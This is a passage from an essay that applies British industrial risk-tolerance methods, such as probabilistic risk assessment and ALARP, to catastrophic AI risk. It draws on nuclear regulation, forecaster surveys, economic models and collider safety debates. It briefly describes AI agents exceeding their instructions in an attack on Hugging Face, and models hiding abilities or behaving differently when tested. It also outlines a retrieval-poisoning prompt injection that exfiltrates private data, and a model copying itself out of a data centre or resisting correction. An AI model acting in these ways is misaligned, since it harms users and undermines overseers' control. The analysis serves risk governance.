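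Analysts draw many thousands of these sequences for each reactor design. They take failure rates from records of similar equipment, and where there are none, they use cautious engineering judgement. To work out the risk to a person from a release of radioactivity, they estimate how much would escape, where the wind would carry it and whether people would be indoors. Then they add up the risks from all the significant causes.

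In the 1988 edition of *Tolerability of Risk*, HSE put the chance that plant failure would cause an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million a year. That figure left out things nobody could yet quantify, including much of human error, so HSE estimated that the true chance was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. By 1992 the analysis covered many of the missing factors, and HSE said that the chance of a large release, which it now defined more precisely, was "significantly lower than 1 in 100 000" a year. This claim was cautious, since its assessors' target for such a release was once in 10 million years of reactor operation, a hundred times rarer.

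HSE also warned readers not to take a figure like 1 in a million literally. The figure meant only that the accident was about a hundred times less likely than something people can judge from experience, such as dying on the roads in a given year. HSE thought the method's main benefit was that it made designers examine the plant systematically, whatever the final number.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, and combine their known failure rates. Nobody can yet do this with a neural network. A model's behaviour also changes when the developer retrains it or gives it new tools, so last year's record may describe an effectively different system. A capable model may also find ways to cause harm that its designers never listed. The paper compares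 assessing AI risk to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

### What testing can show

A developer without data on the parts could test the whole system and count the failures, but for rare failures this takes far too long. If a system has a constant failure rate of λ a year, the chance that it runs for n years without failing is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λn is 3. So if a system has run for n years with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n a year.

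| Limit to demonstrate | Years of operation needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million a year | 3 million |

A single failure along the way raises the 30,000 years to about 47,000.

An AI developer could run 30,000 copies of a model at once, but a year without a catastrophe would demonstrate a limit only on the risk from each copy, and only if the copies ran under realistic and independent conditions. People care about the risk from all the copies together. Suppose a model answers 1 billion requests a year, and the limit is one catastrophic answer in 10,000 years. Then no more than one answer in 10 trillion may be catastrophic. To demonstrate this, the developer would need 30 trillion representative requests without a catastrophe, which is 30,000 years of normal traffic.

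It is also hard to make tests representative. HSE noted that programs have far too many possible inputs to test them all, so engineers test a sample that resembles normal use. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, the best HSE would accept for safety software, a program would have to pass about 30,000 such tests without a failure. For an AI model, a sample of normal use would miss the requests that attackers search for and normal users never make. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

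Bev Littlewood, a software reliability expert who advised HSE on its 1992 document, examined the problem with Lorenzo Strigini in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In a simple version of their argument, somebody starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t years without failing. That person should put the chance that it survives another s years at:

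t / (t + s)

After ten years without failure, the system has only an even chance of surviving ten more, and about a 9% chance of failing in the next year. It would have to run for almost 10,000 years without failure before that yearly chance fell to 1 in 10,000. Anyone who claims higher reliability than a short test supports is relying on other evidence, such as the quality of the design or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini thought that such evidence helps, but not enough to support the most extreme claims, such as meeting the American aviation limit of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* converts this limit to one in 114,155 years of flying.

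Testing is much better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. When about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, that was enough evidence to conclude that such agents exceeded their instructions too often. But the 58% figure comes from one episode in which the agents were in contact with one another. To turn it into a yearly risk, an analyst would also need to know how often similar situations arise in ordinary use and how often they would end in serious harm.

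### The chance that the analysis is wrong

If testing can't demonstrate a very low risk, a developer might try to calculate one. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why such a calculation also has a limit. The analysis itself might be wrong, and the total risk has to include that possibility:

total risk = (chance the analysis is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound)

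Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in a million a year, but outside experts think there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The possible mistake adds 1 in 100,000 to the estimate, bringing the total to about 1 in 91,000, eleven times the developer's figure. Even if the developer improved its safeguards until the calculated risk was zero, the total would still be 1 in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, checking the analysis for mistakes would therefore be more useful than refining it.

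Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish mistakes in the theory, in the risk model built from it and in the calculation. An AI developer might start from the mistaken theory that tests reveal everything an AI system can do, omit a route to harm from the risk model, or misplace a decimal point in the calculation. A second argument from different assumptions offers some protection if it does not share the first one's mistakes.

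HSE made a rough version of the same correction in 1988, when it allowed for omissions from the calculation making the risk up to ten times higher. A factor of ten may be far too little for AI. If the risk would be 1 in 100 a year when a developer's analysis is seriously wrong, the developer must be at least 99% sure of that analysis to claim it meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. Few people are 99% sure of any theory about how the next generation of models will behave.

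### Models of AI risk

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted PRA to these conditions. Nobody can list every way AI could do harm, so their assessors sample the possibilities. They consider what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. They take one aspect at a time, hold the others fixed, and work out what harm becomes possible at the highest level plausible for the system. They also look at combinations, since knowledge of hacking is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network.

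The assessors look for harm that AI systems could cause through competence as well as through failure. Standard tests mostly measure mistakes, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from systems that are good at doing something harmful. Competence and failure can also combine, for example when a system plans well but is bad at noticing side effects.

For each hazard, the assessors trace a path to the final harm, working forwards as in an event tree or backwards as in a fault tree. In one example, an attacker hides instructions in a document and plants it in the collection that a model searches before answering questions. The model later retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards private data to an outsider. The assessors put the likelihood and severity of each path into broad bands, such as one for each power of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions.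 A workbook combines the results into a report card.

The method gives up precision for breadth. Its designers prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Imprecise estimates can still be useful. The British limit on individual risk to the public is 100 times the broadly acceptable level, so an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten could often place a system in the correct region. But an AI assessor who puts a path in the wrong band may never find out, whereas a nuclear analyst can check a pump's assumed failure rate against many real pumps. The total also leaves out any path that nobody thought of.

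A further difficulty with models of deliberate misuse is that they multiply several uncertain probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests dividing a biological attack into five stages (having the idea, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it) and asking separate assessors how much an AI model would help at each. This stops any one assessor from adjusting the total to suit the company. But if each of five estimated probabilities could be wrong by a factor of three, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12, assuming the errors are independent and partly cancel. If all the assessors are too optimistic, the product could be 243 times too low.

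The stages aren't independent either. A group that has already acquired a dangerous virus is probably more skilled than most, so it is also more likely to be able to grow the virus. Suppose 1% of groups are experts with a 90% chance of completing each of the five stages, while the rest have a 10% chance at each. The average chance of success at each stage is then about 11%, and multiplying the five averages gives an overall chance of about 1 in 68,000. The true chance for a randomly chosen group is about 1 in 170, because nearly all the successes come from the experts. To avoid this mistake, assessors must estimate each stage for groups that have completed the previous ones, or model skilled and unskilled groups separately.

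It is easier to start with cyberattacks, since they are common and analysts can compare their estimates with real cases. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, announced that it had chosen them as the proof of concept for its quantitative method. But data on frequent thefts and extortion attempts are less useful for estimating the risk of an attack that would shut down a national power grid.

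### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask well-informed people for a probability instead of using the models. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions) about disasters before 2100, and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and asked some of them about the next 100 years.

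We can convert a probability P over T years to a yearly probability with the formula 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T), which assumes that the risk is the same every year.

| Group | Event caused by AI | Median estimate | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI experts in the tournament | Human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 1 in 3,600 |
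| AI experts in the tournament | The same | 12% | 1 in 610 |
| AI researchers in the survey | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 1 in 1,950 |

The limit of 1 in 10,000 falls between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk. By the experts' estimate, AI exposes everyone to about four times the risk that HSE would tolerate from one large plant. The superforecasters' estimate is half the limit, but still five times the benchmark for new nuclear stations. The gap remained after the tournament's participants spent months exchanging arguments, so a regulator's decision on whether AI met the limit would depend on which group it believed.

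The superforecasters' figure is within the limit only because it spreads the risk evenly over 78 years. If nearly all the risk fell within a critical period of 20 years, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 5,000, which is over the limit. But the estimates cover the whole industry, while the British limit applies to each plant. If ten developers shared the superforecasters' risk equally, each one's yearly risk would be 1 in 200,000.

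Both sources predate today's models, and opinions may have changed since. There is also no record of past extinctions to show whose estimates are better. Skill at predicting elections or inflation over the next year may not carry over to events decades away, and AI experts may have chosen their field partly because they expected it to matter.

The choice of group hardly affects the comparison with the British societal line. Extended far beyond its intended range, the line would allow an event that killed 10% of humanity about once in 82 billion years. The superforecasters' estimate is more than 20 million times that frequency. It would still exceed the line if it were 1,000 times too high, so the uncertainty matters less here than whether the line should apply at all.

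### Using estimates that nobody trusts

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts that risk estimates are not yet good enough to decide whether a company may release a model. It still recommends that companies set a limit on risk and use it mainly to choose their capability thresholds. A company models how a capability could lead to harm and finds the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. It then tests for the capability, which is easier to measure than the risk.

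A risk limit set in advance gives the capability thresholds a common basis. Without one, a company might unknowingly tolerate 100 times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, because different teams wrote the two thresholds. The limit also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

Under the paper's proposal, risk estimates would inform a decision without determining it. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or the regulator, or carry out more tests. If the company had good reason to distrust the estimate, it could keep a capability threshold that the estimate suggested was too loose. That exception is sensible but easy to abuse. Every estimate of AI risk is uncertain, so a company could find a reason to distrust any estimate, and it would have a strong motive to look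 for one only when the estimate was inconvenient.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* ties the risk limit more closely to daily decisions through two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, usually a score on a capability test. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the number of successful jailbreaks a month. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must also reach the level set for it. If the company cannot make its safeguards strong enough, it must pause development until it can.

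In a simple case, the company can calculate one indicator from the other. Suppose criminal groups make 20 serious attempts a year to use a model for a cyberattack that would cause $500 million of damage, and the company will tolerate a 1% yearly chance that one succeeds. If one in 500 attempts made with the model's help succeeds, the safeguards must stop 75% of attempts. If a better model raises the success rate to one in 100, the safeguards must stop 95%.

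In an example that the paper labels fictional, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must have a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million of damage below 1%. The security level measures protection against theft. Such protection would not stop a paying customer from misusing the model, so a real company would need a separate indicator for misuse.

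It is hard to know what a test score of 60% means for the world outside the test. The paper suggests a *Delphi survey*, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. They might identify which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal gang's chance of infecting a large American company rose by ten percentage points. The AI company would then use those tasks as its test. This is more informative than an arbitrary score, but the link between the tasks and the risk still depends on expert opinion, and according to the paper, such links remain hard to establish.

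The indicators also need updating over time. In the example above, if the number of attempts tripled, the safeguards for the better model would have to stop more than 98% of them instead of 95%, even though the model and its test score were unchanged. The paper therefore recommends that companies also monitor outside conditions, such as how much criminals use AI, and repeat their capability tests after release, because new tools and better prompting can make a finished model more capable.

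### Confidence without numbers

The published safety policies of AI companies have mostly described risk in words rather than numbers. Under OpenAI's framework of December 2023, the company rated a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model whose risk was rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue to develop one rated high. The high rating covered a model that could enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Two people could agree that a model deserved this rating even if their estimates of the yearly chance of a disaster differed by a factor of a thousand.

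*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticises such policies more broadly. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, though the three do not claim to speak for the whole institute. They reviewed five companies' frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025, since revised, and found none that stated how much residual risk the company would accept or set out a process for estimating that risk.

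Their main objection is that the frameworks address a list of known dangers rather than the total risk. A company may fail to anticipate, detect or control a dangerous capability. If a model has such a capability and the chances of these three failures are 5%, 10% and 10%, the chance that at least one occurs is 23%. Each stage might look reasonably safe to the team responsible for it, but nobody would have calculated the total.

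A test shows only the minimum a model can do, since a user may later find a better way to prompt it, or the model may have hidden its ability. Collman and colleagues argue that companies often treat test results as the maximum. They also criticise Anthropic for leaving persuasion out of its commitments on the grounds that it did not yet understand the danger well enough. They object that a poor understanding of a danger is no evidence that the danger is small. In the same document, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat that posed a substantial risk.

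They want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the residual risk they are willing to accept, and to explain how they arrived at each. Where knowledge is poor, the estimate should have a wide range. They expect that honest figures would make further development look reckless, and believe this is one reason companies don't publish them. Joe Rogero, one of the three, also co-wrote the paper on adapting PRA, which proposes one method for making such estimates.

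The best argument against relying on risk estimates is that a bad estimate can do more harm than none. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that because the process is subjective, companies could use it to get the results they want and make them look plausible. A published figure of 1 in 50,000 would look like a measurement and reassure people, even if five colleagues had guessed it. Capability tests have their own faults, but outsiders can repeat them. A company that stops when a model passes a test for weapons knowledge may be safer than one that carries on because its analysts calculated a low risk.

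This is a good argument against basing the decision on a risk estimate alone, but a weaker one against publishing the estimate. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* points out that every capability threshold already implies some tolerated level of risk. In its hypothetical discussion, one person fears that a model could cause over a million deaths, and another puts the chance at 5% with the planned safeguards and considers that acceptable. If the 5% were a yearly figure, it would be 5 million times the British line for a million deaths. The two may disagree about the facts, about what is tolerable, or both, and a threshold stated only as a capability doesn't show which.

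The evidence also supports treating high and low estimates differently. A few bad results can show that a risk is too high, but no practical amount of testing can show that it is below 1 in 10,000 a year. A regulator could therefore treat an estimate above the limit as a reason to stop, without treating one below it as permission to proceed. To get permission, the developer would also have to meet the capability thresholds and show that its safeguards had survived attack. This rule would give companies an even stronger motive to produce low estimates, so people outside the company would have to make or check them.

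SaferAI argues that published estimates would also improve with use, as they did in the nuclear industry. The first nuclear estimates were poor, but publication exposed the methods to outside criticism, and experts and regulators refined them together. AI developers could predict how often their safeguards will fail in the next six months and compare the prediction with what happens. They would learn quickly about common failures such as jailbreaks, but much less about the rare disasters that the limits are meant to prevent. A new model might also arrive before they finished correcting the estimates for the old one.

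## Harms with no known upper bound

The worst outcomes that people fear from AI are human extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Both would be far larger than any industrial accident, and both would be irreversible, leaving no chance to correct a mistake. The harm may also have no upper bound if we count the generations who would have lived later. The ALARP formula requires nearly every precaution when the harm is this large, and it gives no usable answer when the harm is unbounded.

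### The formula at 8.2 billion deaths

The death of everyone alive is a finite harm, so the formula still works. A safeguard that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million averts 8,200 expected deaths. At £2 million per death, the safeguard is worth about £16.4 billion, and with a disproportion factor of 10 a developer would have to spend up to £164 billion on it. Even if we count only the nearly 70 million people in Britain, the developer would have to spend up to £1.4 billion.

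Almost any safeguard or delay costs less than that. A developer would have to accept a month's delay costing it £100 million if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.6 billion.

Nobody can measure a change that small. At this scale, whether a safeguard raises or lowers the risk matters far more than by how much. A month's delay might give the developer time to find a dangerous flaw, or it might let a less careful rival release first. The formula gives the delay a net benefit of billions of pounds on the first guess and a net cost of billions on the second.

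For larger risks, the formula can require spending more than the world produces in a year. Removing a 1% chance of extinction would avert 82 million expected deaths, worth £164 trillion at £2 million each, even before we apply a disproportion factor. The VPF can't be extended to risks this large, because someone who would pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death may not have £20,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance.

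### What society could afford

An economic model can account for limited income. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the American practice of valuing a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

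In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The catastrophe either happens or doesn't after ten years. The baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. Each further dollar achieves less and is harder to give up, so the best level of spending stays below total income. It comes to 15.8% of output a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

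That figure gives no weight to people not yet born. It rises to 29.5% when Jones includes future people equal in number to the present population. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner similarly find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of even about 1%, which is near the bottom of the range of expert estimates.

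Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk, so Jones ran his model 10 million times with a wide range of assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending.

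Jones weighs costs and benefits equally, whereas ALARP favours safety. In his equations, valuing each life ten times as highly has the same effect as making the risk ten times larger. At a risk of 0.1%, a disproportion factor of 10 would therefore raise optimal spending from zero to 15.8% of output.

No single developer could spend on that scale. But the British duty doesn't depend on what a company can afford, so a developer that couldn't pay for every worthwhile safeguard would have to stop.

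### Whether to count the benefits lost through delay

Jones assumes in this model that AI development goes ahead. If a developer can also wait, the verdict depends on whose losses count. In the preface to R2P2, HSE describes balancing safety measures against "the costs arising or benefits forgone". Its detailed rules, however, leave out losses to people other than the duty-holder, such as patients who would have received a cure sooner.

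Suppose an AI system would prevent a million deaths a year worldwide, and postponing it for a year would cost its developer £1.2 billion.

| What counts as the cost of a year's delay | Smallest cut in extinction risk that justifies it |
|---|---|
| The developer's losses, with a factor of 10 | 1 in 137 million |
| The million deaths, with a factor of 10 | 1 in 82,000 |
| The million deaths, with no extra weight for safety | 1 in 8,200 |

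If the system has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and delaying it for a year of work would remove a hundredth of that chance, the delay would lower the risk by 1 in 10,000. That reduction is enough under the first two methods but not under the last.

The last method seems fairer if the benefits are real. Asquith's bias towards safety applied to weighing lives against money and effort, so it is no reason to count a death from disease as a tenth of a death from AI. But the million lives saved are a forecast, usually from a company that wants to sell the product. A regulator that counts them should require as much evidence for them as for the claim that the system is safe.

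The acceptable risk also depends on the kind of benefit. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises an earlier model in which Jones asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for explosive economic growth. The growth was worth the risk only if extra income stayed valuable as people became very rich, or if AI also greatly lengthened their lives. A millionaire gains little from a second million but may gain a lot from another 20 years of life. A developer's promise to cure diseases is therefore a much better argument against delay than a promise to make everyone richer.

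Some economists also think that delay could raise the risk. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that we may live in a "time of perils", when people have dangerous technology but are not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. Growing faster might then be best, because it would shorten the dangerous period. This argument is weaker for AI, because the faster growth may come from the same systems that create the danger.

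### Harm that nobody can reverse

The tolerable region depends on operators reviewing their risks and correcting their mistakes. After extinction nobody would be left to do this, and after a permanent loss of control people might be unable to.

HSE requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly if the consequences could be irreversible or could affect future generations, but it does not say how much stricter the measures should be.

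As a rough illustration, suppose a new system has a 1% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe, and a year's research would reveal whether it would. Releasing it now gains a year of benefits but puts the whole future at a 1% risk, so waiting is better if that future is worth more than about 100 years of those benefits. If the research had only a 10% chance of detecting the danger, the future would need to be worth more than about 1,000 years of them for waiting to be better.

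So irreversibility favours waiting only as long as we learn something by waiting. A developer that paused for a year and did no safety research would lose the benefits and learn nothing. In a 2024 paper that Jones cites, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology whose costs are irreversible.

A permanent loss of control might leave everyone alive, and the harm would then not appear on an FN curve or in an ALARP calculation based on deaths. An analyst could instead treat it as equivalent to some fraction of a death for each person. Even if that fraction were a tenth, cutting the chance of losing control by one in a million would justify spending £16 billion, using a disproportion factor of 10. The exact fraction therefore hardly affects which safeguards a developer must adopt, as long as the analyst includes one.

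### When the harm has no upper bound

An AI disaster can't kill more people than are alive at the time, but other measures of the harm have no obvious maximum. Nobody knows how many people would otherwise have been born later, or how bad life could become for survivors under a hostile AI system.

The economist Martin Weitzman examined a similar problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that when we have little data about a new danger, the probabilities we should give to extreme outcomes fall only slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a *fat tail*. In what he called the dismal theorem, he found that under common assumptions about how people value income, society should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more income in the future.

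Suppose an extra pound becomes 100 times as valuable each time incomes fall tenfold, and each further tenfold fall is only ten times less likely than the last. Each fall then adds ten times as much to the pound's expected value as the one before, so the total is infinite. If each further fall were 1,000 times less likely, each would add only a tenth as much as the last, and the total would be finite.

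Few people have data on the most extreme harms, so estimates of their risk depend on an assumption that nobody can check. FN curves can have the same problem. If an accident with ten times as many deaths is less than ten times as rare, the largest possible accidents contribute most of the expected deaths, and analysts know least about those accidents.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, in which the tail is fat enough and the value of extra income rises without limit as people approach destitution. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), thought an unlimited value made little sense. If the value is limited, the infinite result disappears, and a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one.

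The critics seem right that the infinite result comes from the mathematics of the model. People cross roads, which they would not do if they gave their own deaths infinite weight, and the VPF rests on the same observation. But the size of the limit is still hard to choose. Weitzman accepted that a limit would make the result finite, but pointed out that the result would then depend heavily on the limit chosen. A limit based on the 8.2 billion people now alive leaves out everyone who might live later, and including them could make the justified spending millions of times larger.

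### Whether ALARP helps with infinite severity

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if there is even a negligible chance that releasing a model would cause an existential catastrophe, the severity of that catastrophe "would appear to be infinite". They believe that ALARP eases the problem, because gross disproportion gives the developer a point at which it can stop reducing risk and release the model.

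The formula doesn't support this. If the severity is infinite, even a tiny reduction in the harm's probability has an infinite benefit. No cost could then be grossly disproportionate, and the developer could never stop adding safeguards. It couldn't choose sensibly between safeguards either, because halving the probability and lowering it by a millionth would have the same infinite value. ALARP can set a stopping point only after somebody has decided that the severity is finite.

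The claim is more convincing if it refers to how inspectors usually work, since they rely on good practice rather than calculation. A developer could then explain why it had omitted a safeguard without first putting a value on human survival. This is useful, and the three may have it in mind, since they also call for rigorous, context-specific risk assessment. But a developer that omits a safeguard because it costs too much has still compared the cost with a benefit, and has implicitly treated that benefit as finite.

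Even a good ALARP case would not permit the release if a small chance of extinction is above the upper limit.

### When HSE would ban an activity

HSE does not rely on the formula for the most extreme cases, because it believes society will not accept some consequences, however unlikely they are. It gives no example of such a consequence and does not say how many deaths would make one unacceptable. Taken literally, the rule would ban any activity that could conceivably cause extinction, and a critic could imagine such an outcome from much of modern biology and physics.

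The *precautionary principle* is more selective. HSE quotes a version from a 1992 United Nations conference: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. HSE applies the principle to other hazards when two conditions hold:

- There is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely.
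- The uncertainty is so great that nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes confidently enough to continue with an ordinary risk assessment.

Given the state of risk estimation, extinction from AI clearly meets the second condition. The first is more disputable. HSE would accept either a similarity to something already known to be dangerous or a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm could occur, peer reviewed if necessary. It needs only a plausible causal hypothesis, though sceptics can fairly say that nobody has shown every step from today's models to human extinction. The idea that a system more capable than its overseers might pursue goals they did not intend, and resist correction, seems plausible enough, particularly as many AI researchers take it seriously.

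When the principle applies, HSE replaces the missing probability with an assumption. If scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, HSE can assume that it does and require strict controls. The less HSE knows about how likely a harm is, the more it concentrates on the consequences, until it assumes that the harm will happen. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it gives some weight to a persistent lack of evidence after a thorough search.

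For AI, a regulator could assume that a model will try to copy itself out of the developer's data centre, and ask whether the safeguards would stop it. If strict limits on outgoing data would do so, the developer could carry on with those limits in place. Used this way, the precautionary principle keeps the framework usable, because the regulator would have to judge whether the control works but wouldn't need to know how likely the attempt was.

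If the regulator assumes instead that a model can outwit every safeguard and kill everyone, no control is good enough and the risk falls in the unacceptable region. HSE says it would consider a ban if a risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident in any safeguard. It would also consider one if it could not allay society's concerns, even if experts thought the controls adequate.

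Such bans are rare, and HSE's examples are narrow. One, from 1967, covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns directly from a solid into a vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control. Another covers pottery glazes that release too much lead, and came after safer glazes were developed. A third bars people under 18 from certain jobs with lead, mainly because of society's concerns.

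A ban on all frontier AI training would be much broader than any of these, and no substitute would offer the same benefits. A ban on one especially dangerous practice, such as letting an AI system improve itself without human approval, would be a closer equivalent, since other development would continue. For hazards that are already widespread, such as asbestos in old buildings, HSE accepts that a ban is not enough and also requires remedial work. The same would apply to dangerous models that people had already downloaded.

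A regulator could therefore ban a form of AI on these grounds within the British framework. The weakness is that the decision depends heavily on which scenario the regulator chooses. HSE distrusts rules based on worst cases and tells its staff to choose scenarios that could really happen, but people disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

### How physicists judged the risk from colliders

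Physicists have had to decide whether to run experiments that might conceivably destroy the Earth. In 1999, as the Brookhaven laboratory prepared to start its new collider, RHIC, some people worried that it might produce *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of an unfamiliar kind of matter. In the worst case, a strangelet would convert ordinary matter into more strange matter until it had consumed the planet.

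*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Wit Busza and colleagues, concluded that theory alone was enough to exclude the danger. It also cited the Moon, where cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider disputes, the defenders took the Moon's survival as evidence that colliders must be safe.

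The Moon's survival shows only that the risk is below some level, not that it is zero. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked whether that level was low enough. In a separate analysis, Arnon Dar and colleagues had put the chance of a rapid catastrophe during the collider's ten years of operation below 2 in 100 million. With 6 billion people alive, that allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound in the revised paper by Busza and colleagues, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

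Kent also found that the physicists had misread their own figures. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but at the highest risk their bound allowed, running it that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Busza and colleagues first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the claim and said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised paper.

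The 120 deaths are an upper bound, not a forecast, and Kent acknowledged that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. The head of a review panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But the multiplication is a reasonable way to check whether the bound would be reassuring without the theory. Relying on the theory means accepting some chance that the analysis is wrong. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent wrote that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe.

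When CERN built a more powerful collider, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) extended the cosmic-ray argument to white dwarfs and neutron stars. It concluded that any microscopic black holes would present "no conceivable danger". Like the RHIC review, it did not set an acceptable chance of destroying the Earth. The physicists argued that the danger wasn't real or, in HSE's terms, that there was no good reason to believe that serious harm might occur.

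According to an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton had decided that the first atomic bomb test should not go ahead if the chance that it would destroy life on Earth was above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton probably made the figure up, and that it was far too large.

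AI developers cannot use the physicists' defence, because superhuman AI has no natural track record like the billions of years of high-energy collisions that the Moon has survived. No established theory predicts that such AI would be safe either, and in surveys many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent. If governments expected physicists to show that strangelets were practically impossible, it is hard to see why they should expect less of AI developers, except that AI may bring much larger benefits.

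Kent recommended that people agree on acceptable limits before an experiment, do the safety research well in advance, and involve experts with no stake in the outcome. He also suggested that Brookhaven could have run a cautious series of smaller tests before the full experiment. All of these suggestions would suit AI. Developers can train a smaller model first, although a larger one may have abilities the smaller one lacked.

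### Limits proposed for the risk of extinction

Growiec and Prettner derive a limit on acceptable extinction risk specifically for AI. They imagine a benevolent planner who must choose whether to develop transformative AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year but might cause extinction as soon as it takes over. For a planner who is moderately averse to risk and discounts the future at 3% a year, the AI is worth developing only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The growth assumption is optimistic, and slower growth would presumably lower the limit.

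Kent derived his limits, which apply to any global catastrophe, from British guidelines on nuclear waste. As he reads them, a risk of killing about five people is unacceptable if it exceeds one in a million a year. To keep expected deaths below the same level, the chance of killing everyone must be below 1 in a million billion a year. He then counted future generations, a step he called controversial. If 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10 million times as many lives, and the limit would have to be 10 million times lower.

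He also discussed the view that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than natural risks. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide, which could plausibly wipe out humanity, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. This comparison has the same fault as marginal risk, because it does not cap the total risk.

The table puts these beside the British limits, with expected deaths for today's population.

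| Reasoning | Highest tolerable chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth outweighs the risk | 0.28%, once | 23 million |
| British limit on individual risk, applied to everyone | 1 in 10,000 a year | 820,000 a year |
| No greater than the asteroid risk | 1 in 100 million a year | 82 a year |
| British line for large accidents, extended | 1.2 in a trillion a year | 0.01 a year |
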